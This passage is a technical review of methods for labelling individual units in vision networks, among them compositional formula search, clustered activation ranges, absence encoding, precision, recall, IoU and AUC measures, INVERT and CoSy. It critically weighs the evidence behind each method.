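| Formula | Fewest pixels in the mask | Most pixels in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 50 | 60 |
| A AND B | 20 | 30 |
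| A AND NOT B | 0 | 10 |

The same reasoning bounds the number of pixels outside the mask. Combining the most favourable values of I and E gives an upper bound on the formula's score, and combining the least favourable values gives a lower bound.

The program next calculates an upper limit on the score of any formula that extends a partial one, assuming that the remaining concepts are as helpful as any in the dataset could be. Suppose the mask has 600 pixels and a two-concept formula covers 60 pixels inside it and 400 outside. If the third concept can only be added with OR, and no concept shares more than 20 pixels with the mask, the final score is at most (60 + 20)/(600 + 400) = 0.08. If the program has already found a formula that scores at least 0.10, it can discard this formula and all its extensions.

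The program works through the remaining branches in order of their ceilings, calculates exact scores for complete formulas and stops when no branch is left. A branch's ceiling is never lower than the score of any formula in it, so a discarded branch cannot contain the best formula.

On the full Broden labels, where many pixels have several labels, the guaranteed search estimated scores for about 128 million formulas per ResNet unit but calculated exact scores for only 47 on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, compared with 99 minutes for plain beam search with a beam of five and about two minutes for beam search guided by estimates. On a different set of 847 concepts that never overlap, the guaranteed search took only about 90 seconds.

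The guarantee covers only formulas up to a maximum length (three concepts in these experiments) in which no concept appears twice and each new concept joins the whole formula built so far. A formula such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" is therefore excluded, even if four concepts are allowed. The result also depends on the activation range and the list of concepts.

### How much the best formula differs from the one beam search finds

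La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on three networks trained on places, using a beam of five and formulas of up to three concepts. The mean scores in the table include only units for which the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Beam-search formulas that were not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, guaranteed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
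| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The percentages include some formulas that tie for the best score but connect their concepts differently. Such ties make up 17% of the differing formulas in ResNet, 2% in AlexNet and 27% in DenseNet. Beam search therefore fell short of the best score for about 7% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet.

The improvement in score is small, averaging about 0.0004 over all the ResNet units, including those with no change. Making every three-concept formula optimal would barely change an average such as Mu and Andreas's. The comparison doesn't cover their ten-concept formulas, where beam search has seven more steps at which it could discard a useful partial formula.

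The formulas for individual units can change much more. For unit 41 of the ResNet, beam search gave "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. The optimal formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with an IoU only 0.0004 higher, at 0.0691. For unit 39, beam search gave "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435. The optimal formula, "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", has an IoU of 0.0466, but few people would find it a more sensible description of a unit.

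La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that formulas with very different concepts can have similar scores, and they suggest returning several formulas in such cases. These near-ties matter more for the meaning of a unit than the failures of beam search do, because several formulas then describe the unit about equally well, and even a search guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula would not show that it is the right one.

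Formulas with identical scores can give different impressions of a unit. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". "Ball pit" and "dining room" are both labels for whole scenes, and no image in the dataset has both, so the exclusion removes only flowers, some of which are in dining rooms. The formula "ball pit OR (flower AND NOT dining room)" would therefore score the same. The first formula suggests that the unit responds to ball pits as long as they are not in dining rooms, but the dataset has no images that could test this.

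The search that guarantees the highest IoU returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to "flower", the one concept it affects. La Rosa and Gilpin count this as a correction of beam search. But this formula selects exactly the same pixels as the one from beam search, so both have the same IoU, and the guarantee is no reason to prefer either. To find out whether an exclusion matters for a concept, a researcher has to count how many of that concept's pixels it removes.

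## Related and unrelated concepts in one unit's responses

The formulas "indoor greenhouse OR greenhouse OR vegetable garden" and "bookcase OR fire station OR book" have the same logical form. Most people would see one theme in the first, cultivated plants, but would struggle to find one that covers both bookcases and fire stations. A unit whose concepts share a theme may have a meaning broader than any label in the dataset. A polysemantic unit responds to concepts with no shared theme, so it has no single meaning. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

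A unit's meaning can also be narrower than any label. Mu and Andreas call this "specialization" when the formula has the form L1 AND NOT L2, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The operators alone identify a narrowed concept, but a broad concept and a polysemantic unit both produce lists joined by OR. Telling those two apart requires looking at the images and deciding whether the items belong together.

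### The inspection of 128 units

Mu and Andreas examined a random sample of 128 of the 512 units in their ResNet-18, using formulas of up to ten concepts. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

| Judgement | Units | Share of the 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
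| Plainly related words | 50 | 39% | greenhouses, vegetable gardens, vineyards |
| Only a visual property in common | 28 | 22% | cradles, buses, fire escapes |
| Narrowed concept | 10 | 8% | water that is not blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | bookcases, fire stations |

The share of units counted as polysemantic depends most on how one classifies the 28 units whose concepts share only a visual property. The words in their formulas have no obvious connection, but Mu and Andreas counted these units as meaningful because they saw a common feature in the images. For example, they call the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" a detector of vertical rails. A stricter judge who rejected such features would count 68 of the 128 units as polysemantic, raising the share from 31% to 53%. Sampling error from choosing 128 of the 512 units could shift the 31% by only about seven points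 either way.

The verdict also depends on how long the formula may be. The best three-concept formula for unit 16 is "indoor ice rink OR indoor basketball court OR martial arts gym", which looks like a coherent description of sports halls. The ten-concept formula adds windmills, hangars, fire escapes and subway corridors, and Mu and Andreas judged the unit polysemantic. These additions raised the IoU from 0.064 to 0.112, so the longer formula matches the unit's activations better. Unit 36's formula starts as "boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier", which are plainly related. With lighthouses, cannons, roller coasters and dams added, its theme became "complex white structures", and the unit moved into the group whose concepts share only a visual property.

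A high score does not mean that a unit is coherent, either, because a list of unrelated things can match a mask well. Unit 31, which Mu and Andreas labelled "pool tables/others" and judged polysemantic, has an IoU of 0.126 at length 10. Unit 27, which they labelled "dome-like things" and judged coherent, has an IoU of 0.066.

### From a formula to a meaning

The step from a formula to a statement such as "this unit detects vertical rails" is an argument with three premises:

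1. The formula fits the unit's strongest responses.
2. The concepts in the formula share a property.
3. The unit responds to that property.
4. So the unit means that property.

Ten-concept formulas match units' masks with an average IoU of about 0.1. If the mask and the formula cover equal areas, only 18% of each overlaps the other. The match is not much better when counted by image instead of by pixel. La Rosa and colleagues tested three-concept formulas on a ResNet-18 and found that, on average, only 14% of the images containing any of a unit's strongest responses had any of those responses on the formula's concepts. But when an image contained the formula's concepts, the unit responded strongly somewhere on them 53% of the time.

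The formula is therefore a fair guide to only some of the things that activate the unit. A theme in the formula could be missing from most of the images that strongly activate the unit. La Rosa and Gilpin make a weaker claim for these formulas, describing them as expressions of spatial alignment between activations and concepts.

People can find a common property in almost any short list of things if they choose the property after seeing the list. Mu and Andreas's themes include "debris", "flat areas" and "things on grass". The theme "things on grass" covers lighthouses, bullrings, water towers and planes, and they counted that unit as coherent. They labelled another unit "grass/balls/other" and counted it as polysemantic.

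A rater can also mistake a coherent unit for a polysemantic one. Unit 4 was judged polysemantic and labelled "columns/chandeliers", but its formula lists courthouses, throne rooms, ballrooms and embassies. Another rater might have labelled it "grand formal buildings" and called it coherent.

The theme can also change with the choice of formula when several fit about equally well. For unit 41, someone who saw only the formula with rubble and meat might look for rough, broken textures in the images, while someone who saw only the almost equally good formula with pink mountains might look for pink.

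A blind test would show how easily people find themes. Raters would see sets of strongly activating images without knowing which sets came from a single unit and which mixed images from several. If they found a theme in most of the mixed sets, finding one in a single unit's set would be weak evidence of coherence. Mu and Andreas report no such control or rate of agreement between raters.

Even if cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, the rails may not be what activates the unit. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so nobody can calculate an IoU for them or count how many rails in the dataset leave the unit inactive. The missing label may explain why the search returned such an odd list, but it also means that the dataset cannot confirm that rails activate the unit.

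New images could. The table compares two hypotheses about the unit.

| New images | If the unit responds to vertical rails | If it responds to the three objects separately |
|---|---|---|
| Park railings, prison bars, radiators | high | low |
| Cradles with solid sides | low | high |
| Cradles with the bars edited to run horizontally | low | mostly unchanged |

Intermediate results are also possible. For example, the unit might respond to rails only when they are part of a large metal structure, which neither description covers.

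When Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street, the network changed its answer to "fire escape". This fits the idea that cradles and fire escapes have something in common for the network. However, the effect was less reliable across sizes and positions than the effect of pasting in an igloo. And because they pasted in a whole cradle, the result does not show whether its rails caused the change.

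Unit 106, which has the single label "bullring", is hard to interpret even though the words in its longer formula are plainly related. Mu and Andreas conclude that it detects sports fields in general, except football fields, which is a strange exception for a sports-field detector. The unit may be responding to the ground, since bullrings, volleyball courts and batter's boxes often have sand or dirt, whereas football fields usually have grass. If so, it should respond to a bare building site but not to a grass tennis court, while a unit that detects sports fields as such should do the opposite.

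The exception "AND NOT football field" may also mean very little. It removes only pixels that another part of the formula has selected, such as those of a pitch in a football scene. The rule for adding an exclusion allows up to about 14% of the removed pixels to be in the unit's mask. Testing the unit on photographs of football fields would show whether it ignores them.

If all these tests succeeded, they would justify saying that the unit's strong responses depend on vertical rails, or on sports fields. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, and against taking a missing explanation as proof that it doesn't. Their masks also contain only the top 0.5% of activations, so even a perfect result wouldn't show what the unit does the rest of the time.

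Calling a unit "polysemantic" requires the same tests, because the label depends on a person not seeing a connection between the things the unit responds to. Those things might share a texture or an arrangement of shapes that has no name. The evidence that unit 21 responds to two separate things would be much stronger if cropped pictures of bookcases and of fire stations each activated it, and pictures with similar colours and stripes did not.

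### Five ranges of activation instead of one

La Rosa and colleagues studied the weaker responses with a method they call Clustered Compositional Explanations, which gives each unit several formulas:

1. Collect all of the unit's non-zero activations over the probing dataset.
2. Sort them into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that places each number in the group whose average is nearest.
3. Use the lowest and highest value in each group as the limits of an activation range.
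4. Make a mask for each range from the pixels whose activation lies within it.
5. Search for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU for each mask.

The ranges come from K-means rather than fixed percentiles because a percentile limit could split the unit's responses to one concept between two ranges. With more than five ranges, the formulas began to repeat, and fewer than about 30% of them were new.

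The top range includes the usual 0.5% but is wider. The table gives averages for the ResNet-18. The last column covers images with any response in the range and shows the share in which such a response fell on the formula's concepts.

| Range | Unspecialised formulas | Mean IoU | Images where response and formula meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 99% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 56% |
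| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 35% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 21% |

The formulas for the lowest range have by far the best scores, but most of them are lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few lists recur for many different units. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Every range of every unit received formulas of this kind. They therefore call the formulas that the search returns for random activations default labels, and they call a range with a default label unspecialised.

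The arithmetic of IoU explains why the search prefers colours in that situation. Suppose a mask covers a fraction *m* of all pixels, a formula covers a fraction *f*, and the two have nothing to do with each other. By chance they share *mf* of the pixels, so

IoU = *mf*/(*m* + *f* − *mf*) = 1/(1/*m* + 1/*f* − 1).

The intersection over union (IoU) expected by chance rises with the fraction of pixels a formula covers, so the largest formula scores highest. If the mask covers 30% of the pixels, a formula covering half of them scores 0.23 by chance, whereas a concept covering 1% scores 0.01. Every pixel in Broden has a colour name, so joining three common colours with OR easily produces a very large formula.

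For a mask of the top 0.5%, by contrast, a formula covering 2% of the pixels would score only 0.004 by chance, so an IoU of 0.09 at the top of the range is better evidence of a selective response than an IoU of 0.27 at the bottom. Comparing scores from different ranges requires calculating the score expected by chance in each.

A default label shows that no formula of three labelled concepts matched the activations in a range better than a few colours did. Those activations may be random, or the unit might be responding weakly to something without a label. La Rosa and colleagues mention a third possibility, that low values are how the unit filters out the concepts in that range.

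Whether a formula is specialised seems to depend on how close the activations are to zero. The ResNet layer ends with ReLU, so its lowest range holds the values nearest zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a DenseNet-161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative and the values nearest zero fall in the middle range. The share of unspecialised formulas in that layer, from the lowest range to the highest, was 5%, 60%, 95%, 30% and 5%. Strongly negative activations therefore matched specific concepts about as often as strongly positive ones.

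### More specific concepts at higher activations

In layers with ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues observed that formulas became more specific as activation rose, which they call progressive specialisation. Lower activation ranges matched general concepts such as buildings and sky, and higher ranges matched more complex objects. Unit 455 responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings.

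They also noticed that weaker activations tend to surround the object that produces the strongest ones. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the shape of activation maps. Values usually fall off gradually around a peak, and enlarging the map smooths them further. If an aeroplane activates a unit strongly, the weaker values around it fall on the sky. "Sky" can then appear in the formula for a lower range even if sky alone does not activate the unit. Testing the unit on photographs of empty sky would show whether it responds weakly to sky or only to the aeroplane.

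Other units matched unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. Unit 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. An explanation based only on its strongest responses would not show this.

La Rosa and colleagues then inspected 128 units by hand, as Mu and Andreas had done, but counted a unit as coherent only if its formulas in all five ranges were related. About 15% of the units met this standard, and the other 85% or so were polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues say in a footnote that the evaluation is subjective and the figures are only an indication.

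The rise from 31% to 85% does not show that weaker responses are more mixed than strong ones, because a unit has more chances to fail with five formulas than with one. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would fail at least once. The ranges are not independent and the formulas differ in length, so the close match is partly luck, but the stricter standard alone could produce much of the increase.

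The 85% figure also depends on how La Rosa and colleagues treated default labels, and they do not state their rule. They cannot have counted every default label as an unrelated concept, because 93% of units had one in the lowest range and about 15% still passed. But if they counted many of them that way, the 85% would include units that failed only because a list of colours was attached to their near-zero activations.

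Even so, the result is a serious problem for describing each unit with a single label. Most units in Mu and Andreas's sample had a theme among their strongest responses. If the later estimate is even roughly right, few of those themes hold across the whole range of activation, and a full description of most units would need more than one theme.

### Units that respond to the absence of a concept

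Clustered explanations leave out activations of exactly zero. In a layer with ReLU, a unit can output zero either because the input pushed its value below zero or because the input had no effect on it. Suppose a unit adds evidence for Irish setters and subtracts evidence for Sussex spaniels, a similar breed. A photograph with setter evidence of 4 and no spaniel evidence gives 4. Adding spaniel evidence of 3 lowers the result to 1. A spaniel alone gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A photograph of a car, with no evidence for either breed, also gives 0, so the output after ReLU doesn't distinguish the spaniel from the car.

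In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied such effects systematically. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept to that image lowers the unit's activation. The unit needs a negative connection to something that detects the concept. It also needs positive input, from another concept or a constant, so that there is activation to lower.

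They first trained a very small convolutional network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. One output learned to be positive when green was absent, using a negative weight on a green-sensitive channel and a positive weight on a channel that responded to red and blue. The patches that activated this output most contained only red and blue pixels, so they didn't show that green mattered, but the patches that activated it least did show the green pixel.

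They then tested two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 images that activated it most and the 48 × 48 patches from the dataset that activated it least. They pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. For comparison, they did the same with random patches and with the patches that activated the channel or neuron most.

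| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the average activation, while random patches removed only about a tenth. Hesse and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of patch for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. In ResNet-50, the effect was large in the first and last of the four blocks they measured and much smaller in the middle two.

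These counts are good evidence that nearly every channel in the convolutional networks has patterns that lower its response. If a channel's response were lowest only because its preferred concept was missing, random patches would have lowered it about as much, since most of them lack that concept too.

But the counts are weaker evidence that each channel has a meaningful "absent concept". Hesse and colleagues chose the patches because they scored lowest, so we should expect some difference from random patches, and a significant difference can still be small. With larger patches, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, which is possible only if it was measured before ReLU, so part of the drop may come from strongly negative values at the patch itself. ReLU would turn those values into zeros, and the unit's response to the rest of the photograph might hardly change.

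The patches suggest what some of the absent concepts are. In ResNet-50 channels that contribute strongly to a particular class, Hesse and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the channel responds to features of that class and is suppressed by features of similar classes. For example, a channel important for recognising Border collies gave its lowest responses to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed.

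The three similar-looking patches in each channel's illustration were picked by hand from the eight with the lowest activations. For two of the channels, the full set of eight contained several different concepts. A unit can therefore be polysemantic in what suppresses it as well as in what activates it.

None of this confirms the NOT in a compositional explanation. Hesse and colleagues ran Mu and Andreas's search on the two convolutional networks and pasted in patches of the concepts that the formulas excluded. In VGG19, activation averaged 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels, and in ResNet-50 there was no difference. Excluded concepts therefore did not suppress the units any more than random patches did. This fits the search's rule for adding exclusions, which depends only on overlap with the mask.

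Recolouring the water would test a narrowed concept such as "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" more directly than a patch in the corner does. The formula excludes water that is blue, and a blue object beside the water does not change the water's colour. A unit with this formula contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water in a photograph of a swimming hole, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". They do not report the unit's activation before and after, which would show whether blue suppresses it.

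## Judging whether a label fits a unit

A label can be wrong about a unit in two ways. The unit may fire when the concept is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is present (a miss). IoU combines both errors in one number, so it doesn't show which is lowering the score.

Take again the unit whose mask contains 500 pixels and the concept that covers 1,000, with 300 pixels in common. Two simpler ratios separate the errors:

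- Precision is the share of the unit's mask that lies on the concept: 300/500 = 0.6. The other 40% of the mask consists of false alarms.
- Recall is the share of the concept that lies inside the mask: 300/1,000 = 0.3. The unit misses the other 70%.

The IoU of 0.25 follows from these two numbers, because 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. Units that behave very differently can have the same IoU. A unit that never fires outside the concept but misses three quarters of it (precision 1, recall 0.25) has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a unit that covers the whole concept but has three quarters of its mask outside it (precision 0.25, recall 1).

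Researchers can calculate the same ratios from whole images. The invented unit that was active on 80 of 100 dog photographs and on 40 photographs without dogs has a precision of 80/120 = 0.67 and a recall of 80/100 = 0.8.

The images that activate a unit most can reveal false alarms but not misses, because the unit fires on all of them. Suppose a unit fires on 50 photographs of dogs, does not fire on another 9,950 dog photographs, and never fires on anything else. Its top 50 images are all dogs, so "dog" looks like a perfect label, although recall is only 0.005. The top images also leave out any false alarms at moderate activations.

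### Stricter measures for "object detectors"

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked whether units regarded as object detectors would still look like detectors if misses counted too. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then measured 233 units in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 in the next two layers. Those two layers are fully connected, so each unit in them produces one number per image instead of a map.

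They compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to the commonest class among them |
| CCMAS | (mean activation for the class − mean for other images) / (sum of the two means) |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image of any other class does |
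| Maximum informedness | Highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any cut-off, where specificity is the share of other images below the cut-off |
| Localist selectivity | Passed only if every image of the class activates the unit more than every other image does |

No unit passed the localist test. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit that responds most strongly to monarch butterflies. The same unit had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90, and those two scores make it look like an almost perfect butterfly detector.

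Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, another monarch unit, shows how the measures can differ so much. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are monarchs, but these are less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. The other monarchs are spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 of them give an activation of exactly zero.

A lower cut-off includes more butterflies but also other images. The highest maximum informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for monarchs, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that unit's best cut-off were not monarchs. Their other figures imply that the share was at most about 98%. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, can be above the cut-off, compared with up to 1,241 monarchs.

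Either figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 is a monarch, so a random selection would be 99.8% other things. If 98% of the images above the cut-off are other things, monarchs are still about eleven times as common there as in the whole dataset. The unit responds selectively to monarchs, but someone who used it to find them would mostly get images of other things.

The evidence for VGG-16's aeroplane unit has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 85.6%. This corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, which is lower than the monarch unit's. In a collection with few aeroplanes, most of the images above the cut-off would probably show something else.

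CCMAS has a different weakness because it depends only on averages. It reaches its maximum of 1 even if only one image in the class activates the unit, as long as no image outside the class does. One unit in the second fully connected layer scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans.

These examples all come from fully connected layers. In the last convolutional layer, the highest precision was 0.77, so very few units would exceed the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. These low figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because the workers in 2014 could name any theme, whereas Gale and colleagues counted only ImageNet classes. ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so a unit that responds to all dogs would have a low precision for each breed.

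Gale and colleagues dealt with this problem in a further test by grouping classes. They took 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in three networks, and recorded each unit's response to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Only 300 of the photographs were in one of the three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). The table shows how many of the 100 photographs that activated a unit most were of buses.

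| Network and training images | "Bus" units | Highest IoU | Buses in top 100, unit with highest IoU | Buses in top 100, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, places | 7 | 0.15 | 45 and 53 (two units tie) | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, places | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 58 |

All 49 units responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images, so the label reflects a selective response. A random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 53 is far above chance. Some of the apparent false alarms may be street scenes that contain a bus but are labelled as something else, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label.

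Even so, for every unit, at least 42 of the top 100 images were not labelled as buses, and for several units none of the top 100 were buses. One of these units had the highest IoU with "bus" of any unit in its network. Its activations overlap with buses in Broden, but other things in ImageNet activate it more.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that this partly depends on what "object detector" means. One standard they consider reasonable is that a detector should have a cut-off at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms, so that precision and recall are both above one half. Their results show that a precision measured on 60 images, or an IoU above 0.04, does not guarantee that a unit meets this standard. The results are weaker evidence that no unit in any such network could meet it, because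 the researchers tested only units labelled "bus" outside AlexNet and used whole-image labels throughout.

### Sanity checks for the measures themselves

If measures disagree, researchers need a way to choose between them. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each of 18 measures could detect when a label was too broad or too narrow.

They illustrate the problem with six photographs, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit in the example fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet".

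| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision cannot tell "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. Recall cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU identifies the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity instead of treating the unit as a detector of the concept.)

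Their two tests create the same errors artificially. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept for a unit and deletes half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

They ran the tests on units from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives the results for real units.

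| Measure | Score fell with half the labels removed | Score fell with twice the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| AUC, with the unit as detector | 53% | 99.99% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% |

Precision fails the test with extra labels because every active input that had the label still has it, so adding labels can never lower the score. Recall fails the test with missing labels because deleting half the labels at random halves both the number of hits and the size of the concept, which leaves their ratio about the same. Accuracy fails both tests because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, so changing a few labels barely changes the score.

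The result for precision matters most in practice because asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images, as Bau and colleagues did in 2017, is close to measuring precision alone. This test therefore cannot detect a label that is too broad.

Five measures passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1-score. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the random additions and deletions with real broader and narrower categories, such as a class and its superclass.

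Despite its better average, IoU did poorly on the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, where its score fell for only 57% of units when half the labels were missing. It passed easily in the hidden layers, but there Oikarinen and colleagues had defined the correct concept as the one with the highest IoU, which gave IoU an advantage.

One possible reason for the poor result is that IoU behaves almost like recall when a unit's mask is much smaller than the concept. Suppose a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely on a colour that covers 9%. The IoU is 0.5/9 = 0.056. If half of the colour's labels disappear at random, the overlap falls to 0.25%, the concept shrinks to 4.5%, and the IoU is 0.25/4.75 = 0.053. The score hardly changes, although the label now covers only half of the mask. IoU is generally a sound measure, but it does little to penalise labels that are too narrow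 when the cut-off is as strict as Network Dissection's and the concept is large.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that the tests can rule a measure out but cannot prove that it is good. They therefore also compared the measures on units whose function they knew, mostly output units, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of unit and label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and AUC 0.76. Correlation may have done better because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU reduces them to active or inactive. The comparison is limited because hidden units may behave differently from output units, whose function comes from the training task.

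### Ranking images instead of cutting them off

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. Calculating it doesn't require a cut-off. Suppose three images with the concept give activations of 9, 6 and 2, and four without it give 7, 3, 1 and 0. The 9 is higher than all four activations without the concept, the 6 is higher than three of them and the 2 is higher than two. The image with the concept therefore has the higher activation in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A unit unrelated to the concept would have an AUC of about 0.5.

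*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a labelling method based on this measure. INVERT averages each unit's activation map into one number per image, then searches for the concept, or the formula combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT, that has the highest AUC. The search needs only image labels, not outlines of objects.

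AUC also comes with a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, which estimates how likely such a difference in ranking would be if the concept had no relation to the unit. For one unit, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005. The test is less convincing for a label selected by a search, because INVERT's search covered 1,473 ImageNet concepts, and about 70 would pass at the usual 0.05 level even if the unit were related to none of them. A significant result also shows only that the unit responds selectively to the concept.

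Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT's accuracy on output units, whose correct labels come from the training task. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT recovered 73% to 87% of the labels, while Network Dissection recovered about 19%. However, an output unit in a classifier gives a single number, not a map, so Network Dissection had no location to compare with the labelled region. The methods were almost equally accurate on two networks trained to outline objects, where Network Dissection did have maps (98.8% against 95.1% on one, and 95.2% each on the other).

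The missing labels test shows the main weakness of AUC, which can barely change when half of a concept's labels are removed. Suppose 10 images out of 10,000 contain a concept and a unit fires on exactly those 10. If five of the labels are removed, the remaining five cover only half of the images the unit responds to, and the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. But AUC compares the five images still labelled with the 9,995 others, and only five of those others activate the unit as strongly. Counting ties as half, the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975.

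INVERT's own results show this preference for narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUC usually belonged to a single ImageNet class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. They therefore let the user set a minimum size for the concept. As they raised it, the label for unit 88 of a ResNet-18 changed:

| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
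| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The first label has the highest AUC but may not be the best description. The unit may respond fairly well to many large vehicles and best to three kinds of them. To choose between the labels, we need to know how strongly the unit responds to the vehicles that the first one leaves out, and AUC gives those vehicles very little weight.

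### Testing a label on generated images

All the measures so far need a collection of images that people have labelled with the concept. For a free-text label, no such collection may exist. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, make one with a text-to-image model:

1. Give the unit's label to the model as a prompt and generate a set of images, such as 50.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each of them, and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
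3. Compare the two groups, using AUC and the difference between their means in units of the control group's standard deviation.

The generated images have to affect the network much as real photographs do. Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units of four ImageNet networks, and the generated images activated the units slightly more than photographs of the same class did. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49, so the procedure can at least distinguish correct labels from random ones.

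They then compared three labelling methods on 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT was limited to single labels from the dataset. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to choose from a list containing the dataset's labels and the 20,000 most common English words. MILAN generates a description of the images that activate a unit. The table gives the average AUC for the four convolutional networks.

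| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-161, places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT's small lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC means little. INVERT chooses labels by their AUC, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge may favour it, and three of them had also worked on INVERT. On the other measure, the difference in means, CLIP-Dissect was ahead in all four networks.

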